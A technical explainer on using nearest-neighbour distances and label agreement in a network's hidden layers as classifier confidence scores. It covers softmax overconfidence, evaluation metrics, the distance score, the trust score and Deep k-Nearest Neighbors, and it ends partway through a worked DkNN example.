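# Nearest-neighbour distances in a network's hidden layers as a measure of classifier confidence

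## What is being measured, and what should a confidence score do?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "healthy" for a tissue slide. It returns an answer for every input, even one that belongs to no class on the list. A confidence score is a number given with each answer to help a user decide whether to rely on it. Neural networks produce such a number themselves, but it fails in known ways, so researchers have looked for alternatives. One family of alternatives compares the network's internal response to a new input with its stored responses to labelled examples, usually the training data. The distance to the nearest examples and whether their labels match the network's prediction both affect how far the prediction should be trusted, but in different ways.

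### From input to softmax confidence

A neural network computes in layers. Each hidden layer takes a vector g from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a learned offset b and applies a simple function to every entry. The most common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer's output is max(0, Wg + b). The entries of that output are activations, and the whole vector is the layer's representation of the input. The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. A final linear layer turns its output into one score z_i per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

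p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network predicts the class with the largest p_i, and that value is its softmax confidence. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

This formula compares the class scores only with one another and makes no use of the training data, so confidence is high whenever one score is well ahead, for whatever reason. Doubling the three scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. In *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) found that multiplying every pixel of a photograph by 1.3 raised the confidence from 0.92 to 0.97, and multiplying by 0.7 lowered it to 0.88. Their general argument assumes that a larger input produces proportionally larger scores, which is exactly true only for a network without offsets.

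*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a proof that does not need this assumption. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. For any input x, the ray αx must eventually enter a region that it never leaves as α increases, because the regions are convex and finite in number. In that region, the score of class i is α⟨v_i, x⟩ + a_i, where the vector v_i and the constant a_i are fixed. Unless two classes share the same v_i, one class almost always has the steepest slope, so its lead grows in proportion to α and the softmax confidence tends to 1. Dividing all scores by a constant "temperature", a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this.

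Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, but their measurements show a milder form of the same problem. A network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on noise. Training it to give low confidence around noise images reduced its mean confidence to 0.100 on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 0.263 on house numbers. Confidence stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images but show other classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class whose score dominates far from the data, so that confidence in the original classes no longer approaches 1 there. This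 guarantee covers only inputs far from the data, so it helps little with a photograph of an animal that is not one of the classes.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each class score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, so the scores become nearly equal and the confidence approaches one divided by the number of classes. This formula explicitly includes distance to the training data, unlike the softmax on a ReLU network.

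### Three jobs for one number

Confidence scores are used for at least three purposes. Error detection means ranking a classifier's correct predictions above its wrong ones. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as an unseen class. Calibration means that the score matches the probability of being correct, so 80% of predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

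A toy example shows how much these can differ. Inputs a to e belong to classes the network was trained on, and it classifies four of the five correctly. Input u belongs to a class absent from training.

| Input | Prediction | Score A | Score B | Distance to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | correct | 0.80 | 0.990 | 2.0 |
| b | correct | 0.80 | 0.980 | 2.2 |
| c | correct | 0.80 | 0.970 | 2.5 |
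| d | correct | 0.80 | 0.960 | 3.0 |
| e | wrong | 0.80 | 0.950 | 1.5 |
| u | unseen class | 0.80 | 0.995 | 9.0 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated on the five familiar inputs, four out of five being correct, and useless for choosing among them. Score B puts the one error below every correct prediction, yet its values are much too high and it ranks the unseen class first. The distance isolates u at once but makes e, the error, look like the safest prediction of all. (An input can sit in the middle of the wrong class.)

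The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, one lowers a threshold step by step and plots the share of correct predictions that score above it against the share of wrong predictions that do. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) notes that the area under this curve is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Ties count half, so chance is 0.5. The table has four pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction on familiar inputs. Score B orders all four properly and gets 1, the distance orders none and gets 0, and Score A gets 0.5. When the two groups are instead familiar and unfamiliar inputs, Score B gets 0 and the distance gets 1.

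Calibration error needs the values themselves. The common version sorts N predictions into bins B_m by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

calibration error = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) · |share correct in B_m − mean confidence in B_m|

On the five familiar inputs, Score A has a calibration error of 0. Score B's five predictions all fall in one bin, where the mean score is 0.97 but the fraction correct is 0.80, so its error is 0.17. A raw distance must be converted into a probability before its calibration error can be computed. Calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. When u is added to the five, only four of the six predictions are correct, and Score A is too high as well.

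Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the score is used. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that ranking is enough when a system only filters out doubtful cases, because an engineer can set the cut-off on held-out data ("reject the worst 20%") without interpreting the numbers. Calibration matters when a person reads the number or a rule refers to it. Improving calibration need not improve ranking, and a correction that applies an increasing function to the score cannot change the order. Some corrections may even make ranking worse. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites a 2022 claim by Zhu and colleagues that most calibration techniques blur the separation between correct and wrong predictions, and disputes it only for certain tasks and with suitable techniques.

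### Risk and coverage

A system that may decline to answer faces a trade-off between coverage and risk. Coverage is the fraction of inputs on which it keeps its prediction, and risk is the error rate among those predictions. Lowering the confidence threshold for keeping a prediction traces out a risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better.

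With the same five inputs, Score B keeps a, b, c, d and e in that order. The risks are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, and their average is 0.04. The average would be 0.09 if the error ranked fourth, 0.257 if it ranked second and 0.457 if it ranked first. Moving the error up one place therefore adds 0.05 at the bottom of the list and 0.20 at the top. Traub and colleagues regard this as a flaw because it puts too much weight on high-confidence failures. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. In the example, each step up then adds 0.04. On their benchmark, this change altered the ranking of confidence scores on five of six data sets, so a narrow win in AURC should be treated with some caution.

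The AURC also reflects how accurate the classifier is, and opinions differ on whether it should. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) treats accuracy as a confounder, because a more accurate model gets a lower AURC even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues want accuracy included, because some scores require changing the network, which changes the errors it makes. One of their examples is ConfidNet, a trained add-on that estimates confidence. It had beaten Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs with randomly disabled units, on AUROC. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 its AURC (times 1000, as in all the figures below) was 67.0, against 72.7 for ConfidNet. The dispute matters little for neighbour scores on a finished network, since the predictions stay the same and only their ranking by confidence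 can differ.

Rounding can also weaken the softmax baseline. In 32-bit arithmetic, very high confidences round to exactly 1 and become ties. For a vision transformer (a large pretrained image network) on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found an error-detection AUROC of 0.859 in 32-bit precision and 0.949 in 64-bit. A rival score could therefore easily beat the baseline computed in 32-bit but lose to the same baseline computed in 64-bit.

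Real classifiers show the same conflict between jobs as the toy example. Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the class averages after adjusting for the spread of the data. For a vision transformer trained on house numbers, the distance had an AURC of 5.21 on ordinary test images, worse than the softmax's 4.02. When the test included digit classes held out of training, the distance did better than the softmax, with an AURC of 124 against 147.

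Newer results are consistent with this. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved the detection of unfamiliar images, but it made softmax confidence worse at ranking the network's own errors. They also tested mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images, counting every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. When the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data, softmax confidence had an AURC of 202.59 (lower is better) and a nearest-neighbour distance had 220.78. When they were very different, the nearest-neighbour distance did better, with 347.05 against 368.07 for softmax confidence.

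Li and colleagues conclude that a system should use two scores, one for familiarity and one for correctness, each with its own threshold. Softmax and neighbour distance together reached 197.30 and 334.68. Those figures are optimistic because the metric uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data at each coverage level, so the combination cannot do worse than softmax alone.

### Distance and labels among the nearest neighbours

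A k-nearest-neighbour search needs a reference set of n labelled examples, each stored as its representation at a chosen layer. For a new input, the program computes the representation x, measures its distance to every stored vector and keeps the k closest. The Euclidean distance between x and y is the straight-line length √Σ_i (x_i − y_i)². The cosine distance, 1 − (x·y)/(‖x‖‖y‖), depends only on the angle between the vectors. The choice of distance can change the nearest neighbour. From x = (1, 0), the point (1, 1) is closer than (4, 0) by Euclidean distance (1 against 3), but (4, 0) is closer by cosine distance (0 against 0.29). If all vectors are first scaled to length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals twice the cosine distance, so both give the same neighbours. Scaling discards the length of the representation, which may carry useful information.

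The distance to the k-th neighbour, r, leads to an estimate of how densely the reference examples lie around x. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume v·r^d, where v is the volume of the ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions). It holds k of the n examples, so it contains roughly a fraction k/n of the probability. Density is probability per unit of volume, hence

p(x) ≈ k / (n·v·r^d)

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* (2016) credits the estimate to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965). They suggested a k of about √n, according to *Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014), which would be about 224 for 50,000 training images. With n = 1000, k = 10, d = 2 and r = 0.5, the density is 0.0127, and doubling r divides it by four. In d dimensions, doubling r divides it by 2^d, which begins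 to show why high dimension causes trouble. Ranking doesn't require v or d, because with k and n fixed a larger r always means a lower density, so r alone gives the same order and the same AUROC.

*Optimal Recovery of Local Truth* notes that the estimate depends on how distance is measured as well as on k. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, prove that when the data fill a bounded region of unknown shape, the average error shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate, but the worst-case error does not converge to zero. The estimate is too low at the edge of the region because a ball there extends into empty space. Atypical but legitimate inputs are likely to lie at such edges.

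The labels of the neighbours come in through Bayes' rule, which Subramanya and colleagues also use for confidence, with bell-shaped densities in place of neighbour counts. The probability of class c given x is the density of class c at x, times the frequency of class c, divided by the total density at x. Suppose that n_c of the n reference examples belong to class c, and k_c of the k neighbours do. The same ball then yields all three ingredients:

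- density of class c: k_c / (n_c·v·r^d)
- frequency of class c: n_c / n
- total density: k / (n·v·r^d)

Multiplying the first two gives k_c / (n·v·r^d), and dividing by the third leaves

P(c | x) ≈ k_c / k

The estimated probability of a class is its share of the neighbours. When c is the class that the network predicted, this share is the label agreement. The volume v·r^d cancels, so the estimate does not reflect how far away the neighbours are. If eight of ten neighbours carry the predicted label, the estimate is 0.8 whether the tenth-nearest lies at distance 0.5 or 50, although in two dimensions the estimated density differs by a factor of 10,000.

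Giving each class its own ball keeps some of the distance information. *Nonparametric Divergence Estimation with Applications to Machine Learning on Distributions* (2012) estimates the densities of two separate samples this way, using a k-th neighbour distance for each. If classes a and b have distances r_a and r_b for the same k, Bayes' rule gives odds of (r_b/r_a)^d in favour of a. The trust score that Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) propose in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* is also based on a ratio of distances. But multiplying both distances by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so it still doesn't capture absolute distance.

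This loss matters most far from the data. As x moves away in a fixed direction, its Euclidean neighbours become the reference examples that lie furthest out in that direction, and these may well all belong to one class. If they do, label agreement settles at 1, as the softmax confidence of a ReLU network does, while r keeps growing. Neighbour-based scores differ largely in how they use label agreement and distance. The k-th neighbour distance does not use labels, credibility builds on label agreement across layers, and the distance score weights each agreeing neighbour by how near it is.

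## How are distances to same-class and other-class examples turned into a score?

Two early scores combine the neighbours' labels with their distances. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, use a weighted vote in which nearer neighbours count more. Jiang and colleagues divide the input's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. Both scores compare the predicted class with other classes, but neither measures how far the input lies from the training data as a whole.

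### The distance score

Mandelbaum and Weinshall take representations from the penultimate layer and find the k training examples nearest to the input by Euclidean distance. They assume that the likelihood of two inputs sharing a class is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance between their representations. A neighbour at distance 0 therefore has weight 1, a neighbour at distance 1 has weight 0.37, and one at distance 5 has only 0.007. The distance score is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to neighbours with the predicted label:

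D(x) = Σ_{j: y_j = ŷ} exp(−d_j) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

Here d_j is the distance to the j-th neighbour, y_j is that neighbour's label and ŷ is the class the network predicted. The denominator sums over all k neighbours, and the numerator includes only those whose label matches the prediction. The result lies between 0 and 1. If every weight were 1, it would be the fraction of neighbours whose label matches the prediction.

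Suppose the network predicts class A, and the four nearest neighbours are two examples of A at distances 1 and 1.2 and two of B at 1.5 and 2. Their weights are 0.368, 0.301, 0.223 and 0.135. The weights for A sum to 0.669 out of a total of 1.028, so the distance score is 0.65. Label agreement is only 0.5, because it counts all four neighbours equally, even though the examples of A are closer.

The exact formula seems to matter little. Mandelbaum and Weinshall found that the number of neighbours, k, could be as large as the number of training examples per class, which is 500 for CIFAR-100, and that 50 often worked as well. Counting agreeing neighbours, or weighting them by one over the distance, performed about as well as the exponential. They could also cut the reference set to 5% of its size without affecting performance, which partly addresses the concern about storing and searching all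 the training data.

### The trust score

Jiang and colleagues compute the score in two steps. They first clean the reference set, one class at a time. For each example, they measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within the same class, with k = 10 in their experiments, and drop the fraction α of the class for which this distance is largest. The dropped examples lie in the sparsest regions and may be outliers or mislabelled. The remaining examples approximate the region where the class is dense.

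The second step takes the new input and computes

trust score = (distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class)

In the example above, the ratio is 1.5 / 1 = 1.5. A value above 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier on the cleaned data would make the same prediction, and a value below 1 means it would choose another class. The ratio grows without limit as the input approaches an example of the predicted class.

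The cleaning step can matter because only two stored examples determine the ratio. Suppose the data also contain a stray example of class B at distance 0.5, far from the rest of its class. Without cleaning, the trust score falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which suggests the prediction is wrong. If cleaning removes the stray example, the score stays at 1.5. The distance score has no cleaning step, but its other neighbours reduce the stray example's effect, and it falls from 0.65 to 0.41.

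The method works with any classifier, including ones that aren't neural networks, because it needs only predictions from the classifier. The distances can be computed from the raw inputs or from any hidden layer. Jiang and colleagues also suggest variants, such as using the distance to a class average or first removing examples whose neighbours carry different labels. Their published code includes this filter, but they did not test it.

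### Shifting and stretching the distances

The same four neighbours show what each score leaves out. The table changes all the distances together and keeps the labels fixed.

| Change | Class A (predicted) | Class B | Distance score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 and 1.2 | 1.5 and 2 | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| add 10 | 11 and 11.2 | 11.5 and 12 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| multiply by 10 | 10 and 12 | 15 and 20 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
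| divide by 10 | 0.1 and 0.12 | 0.15 and 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.50 |

The distance score is a softmax over the neighbours, with minus the distance as each neighbour's input, so it depends only on differences between distances. Adding a constant c to every distance multiplies every weight by exp(−c), and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The trust score is a ratio of distances, so it stays the same when every distance is multiplied by the same constant.

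Neither score measures absolute distance. This fits poorly with Mandelbaum and Weinshall's description of the distance score as an estimate of local density, "monotonically related" to the density of similarly labelled training examples nearby. In the table, multiplying the distances by ten raises the score from 0.65 to 0.99, and adding ten leaves it unchanged, even though both changes make the neighbourhood sparser. The formula is closer to an estimate of the probability of the predicted class relative to the others, given that the input belongs to one of the classes.

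The distance score also depends on the scale of the representation, which is partly an arbitrary result of how the network was built and trained. If the distances are very small, all the weights are nearly equal and the score approaches label agreement. If they are very large, the closest neighbour outweighs all the others, and the score approaches 1 or 0 depending on that neighbour's label. Mandelbaum and Weinshall tried to correct for scale by dividing the distances by a typical value, such as their mean, but found that this made the results worse.

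An input that moves away from the data in a straight line produces this kind of shift, because all its distances grow by nearly the same amount. Subramanya and colleagues argue that confidence should fall in this case, since a point at infinity is about equally far from every class. Whether it does depends on how a formula compares the distances. In a simple example, two classes have one stored example each, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and an input moves off to the right while the classifier predicts the class at 1. The last column uses the bell-shaped densities of Subramanya and colleagues, each with a spread of 1.

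| Position of input | Distances | Trust score | Distance score | Bell-shaped densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 9 and 10 | 1.11 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 99 and 100 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 1.0000 |

Bell-shaped densities put squared distances in the exponent. As an input moves away from the training data, the gap between the squares keeps growing, so confidence tends to 1, as it does for the softmax of a ReLU network. The distance score stays the same. Of the three, only the trust score moves towards its neutral value of 1, as the argument about points at infinity requires. But an input halfway between two classes also scores 1, so a user who sees 1.01 cannot tell whether the input resembles two classes equally well or none of them.

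### Training the network for distance scoring

An ordinary classifier has no direct incentive to arrange its representations so that distances are meaningful. It only needs the final linear layer to separate the classes. Mandelbaum and Weinshall therefore changed the training as well as the score. Their first method adds a pairwise loss to the usual classification loss:

total loss = classification loss + 0.2 · (average pair loss)

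The loss for a pair of training examples at distance d is

- d, if they belong to the same class
- max(0, 25 − d), if they belong to different classes

Training pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes at least 25 apart. Two examples of different classes add 5 to the loss at distance 20 and nothing at distance 30. The margin of 25 also sets the scale of the representation. On that scale the exponential weights fall very steeply, to about 10⁻¹¹ for a neighbour at distance 25.

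Their second method is adversarial training, which other researchers developed to make networks robust against small malicious changes to an image. At each training step, the program shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the loss, and the network learns from both the original and the altered image. Mandelbaum and Weinshall had not expected this to help with distances, but they suggest it may push apart nearby examples with different labels.

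The error-detection experiments used CIFAR-100, STL-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The strongest competing score was usually the entropy of the softmax output, −Σ_i p_i log p_i. Entropy is low when the network gives nearly all the probability to one class and high when it spreads the probability over many, so low entropy counts as high confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

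| Data set | Training | Entropy | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | normal | 0.833 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-100 | pairwise loss | 0.837 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 0.851 | 0.843 |
| STL-10 | normal | 0.806 | 0.798 |
| STL-10 | pairwise loss | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| STL-10 | adversarial | 0.816 | 0.863 |
| SVHN | normal | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| SVHN | pairwise loss | 0.907 | 0.925 |
| SVHN | adversarial | 0.918 | 0.925 |

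On normally trained networks, the distance score was clearly behind on CIFAR-100, slightly behind on STL-10 and tied on SVHN. With the pairwise loss, it was ahead on all three data sets. The formula was the same throughout, and simple neighbour counts did about as well, so the improvement came mainly from the training.

On STL-10, the pairwise loss lowered entropy's result from 0.806 to 0.786, which accounts for part of the distance score's 0.038 lead. Against the entropy of the normally trained network, the lead is 0.018. On SVHN, the same comparison cuts the lead from 0.018 to 0.009. Comparing scores across networks is imperfect, though, because each network makes different errors. On CIFAR-100, entropy with adversarial training reached 0.851, nearly matching the best distance score of 0.853. Mandelbaum and Weinshall call the improvement significant in all cases, but that is hard to accept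 for a difference of 0.002 without any measure of spread. The strongest evidence for the distance score is the STL-10 result with adversarial training, where it reached 0.863 and entropy reached 0.816.

Not every change to the network helped. With Monte Carlo dropout, the distance score dropped to 0.726 on CIFAR-100 and 0.671 on STL-10, far below entropy. Combining the pairwise loss with adversarial training was worse than using either alone.

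Another experiment took representations and neighbours from one network, trained with the pairwise loss, and used them to score the predictions of a second network. On CIFAR-100, this reached an AUROC of 0.876 for predictions from normally trained networks, compared with 0.844 for the entropy of a pair of such networks and 0.775 when each network used its own neighbours. Mandelbaum and Weinshall found this surprising and did not explain it. One plausible reason is that separately trained networks often make different mistakes, so neighbours from one can help detect the other's errors. A user could also leave a deployed classifier unchanged and train another network to score its predictions.

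They also tested unfamiliar inputs by mixing house numbers into the test set of a network trained on STL-10. The distance score again did worse than entropy with normal training (0.798 against 0.810), but better with adversarial training (0.901 against 0.870). In the reverse test, with house numbers familiar and STL-10 unfamiliar, it did worse with normal training (0.904 against 0.917) and slightly better with adversarial training (0.996 against 0.992). The score does not measure absolute distance, but it can still detect unfamiliar images if they tend to land among neighbours with mixed labels. If an unfamiliar image's neighbours all belong to the predicted class, the score equals 1 however far away they are, so it cannot detect that the image is unfamiliar.

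### Other losses that shape the distances

The pairwise loss is a contrastive loss. The main alternative is triplet loss, which takes an example, a second from the same class and a third from another class, and requires only that the third be farther from the first than the second is, by some margin. It does not force examples of one class onto a single point. *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (2025) reports that contrastive loss tends to collapse each class into a tight cluster and blur finer distinctions, whereas triplet loss preserves more spread within classes and clearer gaps between them. Triplet loss also gave better classification and retrieval on four image data sets.

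*Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven losses on five image-retrieval data sets and found a similar trade-off. Contrastive loss made the classes compact quickly, through many small updates, but may have oversimplified them. Triplet loss kept more variety and was better at finding the single best match when classes were hard to tell apart.

These results seem to favour triplet loss, but Mandelbaum and Weinshall got worse confidence scores with triplet loss and other losses that leave some distance between examples of the same class, especially when there were many classes. The two findings need not conflict, because retrieval requires fine distinctions within the neighbourhood, while a confidence score mostly has to separate the predicted class from the rest. Neither of the newer comparisons tested how well a classifier's errors can be detected, so it is not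 known whether triplet loss would do better at that with today's networks.

A more radical approach is to make the prediction itself depend on distance. Xing, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration*, replaced the final linear layer with a comparison to class centres. The centre μ_c is the average representation of class c, h is the representation of the input, and the probability of class c is

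p(c | x) = exp(−d(h, μ_c)) / Σ_k exp(−d(h, μ_k))

This resembles the distance score, but it uses one centre per class instead of the neighbours, and the network learns to make these probabilities accurate. The predicted class is the one with the nearest centre.

Xing and colleagues then sorted test images by their distance to a class centre and measured the accuracy at each distance. Accuracy fell steadily to almost zero as distance to the centre of the true class grew, which made that distance an excellent guide to whether the network was right. Distance to the centre of the predicted class was a poor guide, because a misclassified image may lie very close to the wrong centre, as input e did in the toy example of the previous section. Only this second distance can be computed when the network is in use, since the true class is unknown.

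One method trains a small additional network on the training examples the classifier gets wrong. This network outputs a noise level for each input, which tends to be higher for inputs far from the centre of their true class. The method adds noise of that size to the input's representation twenty times and averages the resulting probabilities, so a high noise level lowers the confidence. On CIFAR-100, its calibration error was 1.1%, compared with 19.1% for ordinary training, 10.9% for the trust score and 2.5% for temperature scaling. Its accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training.

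Calibration improved substantially only when the distance-based representation was combined with learning from errors. The calibration error was 18.9% when the additional network used the distance-based representation but learned from all training examples, and 18.3% when it learned from errors on an ordinary representation. These results concern calibration, not error detection.

### The theorem behind the trust score

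The distance score is based on an assumption and some experiments, while Jiang and colleagues offer a proof for their score. The proof compares a classifier with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the class with the highest true probability for the given input. No classifier can have a lower error rate, but the Bayes-optimal one still makes mistakes where classes overlap.

The theorem makes two kinds of assumption, one of which concerns the shape of the data. Most examples of each class must lie on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The rest may be noise, provided they make up a smaller fraction of the class than α, the fraction that the first step removes. The dense region of each class must also have a reasonably clear edge and no arbitrarily thin parts.

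The other assumption links distance to probability through a margin γ. For any input and any two classes, if the input's distance to the dense region of the first class, divided by its distance to that of the second, is less than 1 − γ, then the first class must be more probable.

Under these conditions, and with enough training data, the following holds with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once:

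- if the trust score is below 1 − γ, minus a correction, the prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one
- if one divided by the trust score is below 1 − γ, minus a correction, the two predictions are the same

With γ = 0.2 and the corrections left out, a trust score below 0.8 implies disagreement, one above 1.25 implies agreement, and one in between implies neither. The worked example's score of 1.5 therefore implies agreement, but adding ten to the distances lowers it to 1.05, which implies neither.

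The corrections allow for errors in estimating the dense regions, and they shrink as data accumulate. How fast they shrink depends on the dimension of the surface, not the surrounding space, and can still be slow. One term in the bound on the estimation error shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)) for n examples on a d-dimensional surface, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data when d is 2 and about a million times as much when d is 10.

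Jiang and colleagues stress that a classifier can agree with the best possible (Bayes-optimal) classifier and still be wrong. Suppose inputs in some region belong to class A with probability 0.55 and to class B with probability 0.45. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts A there. Another classifier that also predicts A may get a high trust score, but it will still be wrong 45% of the time. A low score therefore indicates an unreasonable prediction, but errors caused by real ambiguity in the data can go undetected.

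Much of the theorem's conclusion is already contained in the margin assumption, which states that relative distance indicates the more probable class. The proof then shows that the program can estimate these distances well enough from a finite sample. For a hidden layer, the assumption has to hold for distances between representations, and training a network only to classify does not guarantee this. The theorem also assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, so it does not cover inputs from unseen classes.

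### The trust score on tables and images

Jiang and colleagues ranked test examples by trust score, then measured the share of correct predictions among the highest-ranked examples and the share of wrong predictions among the lowest-ranked. They used five small tabular data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmarks, with three kinds of classifier: a neural network, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) and logistic regression. The trust score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence at both ends of the ranking.

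The trust score also did better than a ratio between the distances to the two nearest classes, which ignores the classifier's prediction. That ratio measures how clearly an input belongs to its nearest class, but not whether the classifier chose that class. The comparison suggests that much of the trust score's value comes from checking one classifier against another of a very different kind.

Such a check should become less useful as the classifier improves. To test this, the researchers compared the trust score with a neural network's confidence at successive stages of training on a data set of handwritten digits. The trust score performed better at every stage, but its lead shrank as the network became more accurate.

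Results on larger image data sets were much weaker. Jiang and colleagues used networks with accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 95.5% on SVHN, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. They computed distances from the class scores before the softmax, from the layer below, and from a version of that layer compressed to 20 dimensions. The trust score gave little or no improvement over softmax confidence, and the choice of layer made little difference. They describe their CIFAR-100 findings as "essentially a negative result".

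High accuracy could explain the small gains on the first three data sets, but not the failure on CIFAR-100, where the network misclassified three images in ten. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to high dimension. That may contribute, but the score still failed after they compressed the layer to 20 dimensions. Earlier results from Mandelbaum and Weinshall suggest that training also matters. Their distance score also failed on a normally trained CIFAR-100 network, but recovered after training with the pairwise loss changed the representation. Jiang and colleagues did not retrain their networks this way.

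They also skipped the cleaning step on these image datasets to save computation, and reported that choosing α by cross-validation did not help. The theorem requires α to be greater than zero, so it does not strictly apply to the version they ran on images.

Later methods tend to use the trust score, or the distances it is computed from, alongside the network's own output. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a method that finds the K nearest neighbours in every class and converts each distance into a similarity. A learned model then combines these similarities with the classifier's full output. Because each similarity depends on a single distance, the model can in principle use absolute distance, which is lost in the trust score's ratio.

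Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, applied the original ratio to much larger image data sets, using the penultimate layer and no cleaning step. They measured how it correlates with the rank of the true class, which is 1 when the prediction is correct, 2 when the network ranks the true class second, and so on. The rank correlation was −0.53 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and −0.43 on Places365, a collection of scenes, so higher trust scores tend to go with better predictions even at this scale. The linear correlation was only −0.09 on ImageNet and −0.02 on Places365, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

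Kaur and colleagues wanted to improve conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one for, say, 90% of inputs. The guarantee is an average, and coverage can be much lower for inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. They let the size of the set depend on both softmax confidence and the trust score. When they grouped the ImageNet test images by confidence and by the rank of the true class, the groups' average departure from 90% coverage fell from 33.1 to 23.7 percentage points, but the average set grew from 4.3 to 22.4 labels. On a version of Places365 with very uneven class sizes, the departure fell from 13.2 to 11.8 points and the average set shrank from 43.5 to 37.1 labels. They did not compare against a version that uses softmax confidence alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the trust score.

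## What does agreement among neighbours' labels, layer by layer, show?

The distance score and the trust score each use neighbours from a single layer, but the training examples closest to an input at a network's first layer may be far from it at the last. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours at all layers and count how many have a label other than the predicted one. They compare this count with the counts for held-out examples to judge whether so much disagreement is unusual. Their method, DkNN, predicts the class from the neighbours' labels and does not use the softmax.

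### Counting the labels that disagree

The method leaves the trained network unchanged. For a new input x, a program finds the k nearest training examples at each layer by cosine distance and records their labels. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations, so Papernot and McDaniel speed up the search with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar vectors in advance and searches only the matching groups.

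The program then tries every class j as a candidate label. The nonconformity score of a candidate is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that carry some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of the k neighbours at layer λ whose label is not j)

This count means little on its own. Two disagreeing neighbours out of 15 might be unusual for clean scans of digits and ordinary for blurred street photographs. The comparison comes from a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. The program computes the nonconformity score of each calibration example with its true label. The p-value of candidate j is the share of calibration examples that score at least as high as the new input does with label j:

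p_j(x) = (number of calibration scores ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration examples)

A large p-value means that many ordinary examples have at least as much disagreement around their true label. DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports two numbers with it:

- credibility, the largest p-value
- confidence, one minus the second-largest p-value

In a network with three layers and k = 5, for example, an image has 15 neighbours, of which 13 carry the label "3" and two carry "8". Of the 100 calibration examples, 40 have scores of at least 2, and one has a score of at least 13.

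| Candidate label | Neighbours with that label | Nonconformity score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 13 | 2 | 0.40 |
| "8" | 2 | 13 | 0.01 |
| any other digit | 0 | 15 | at most 0.01 |

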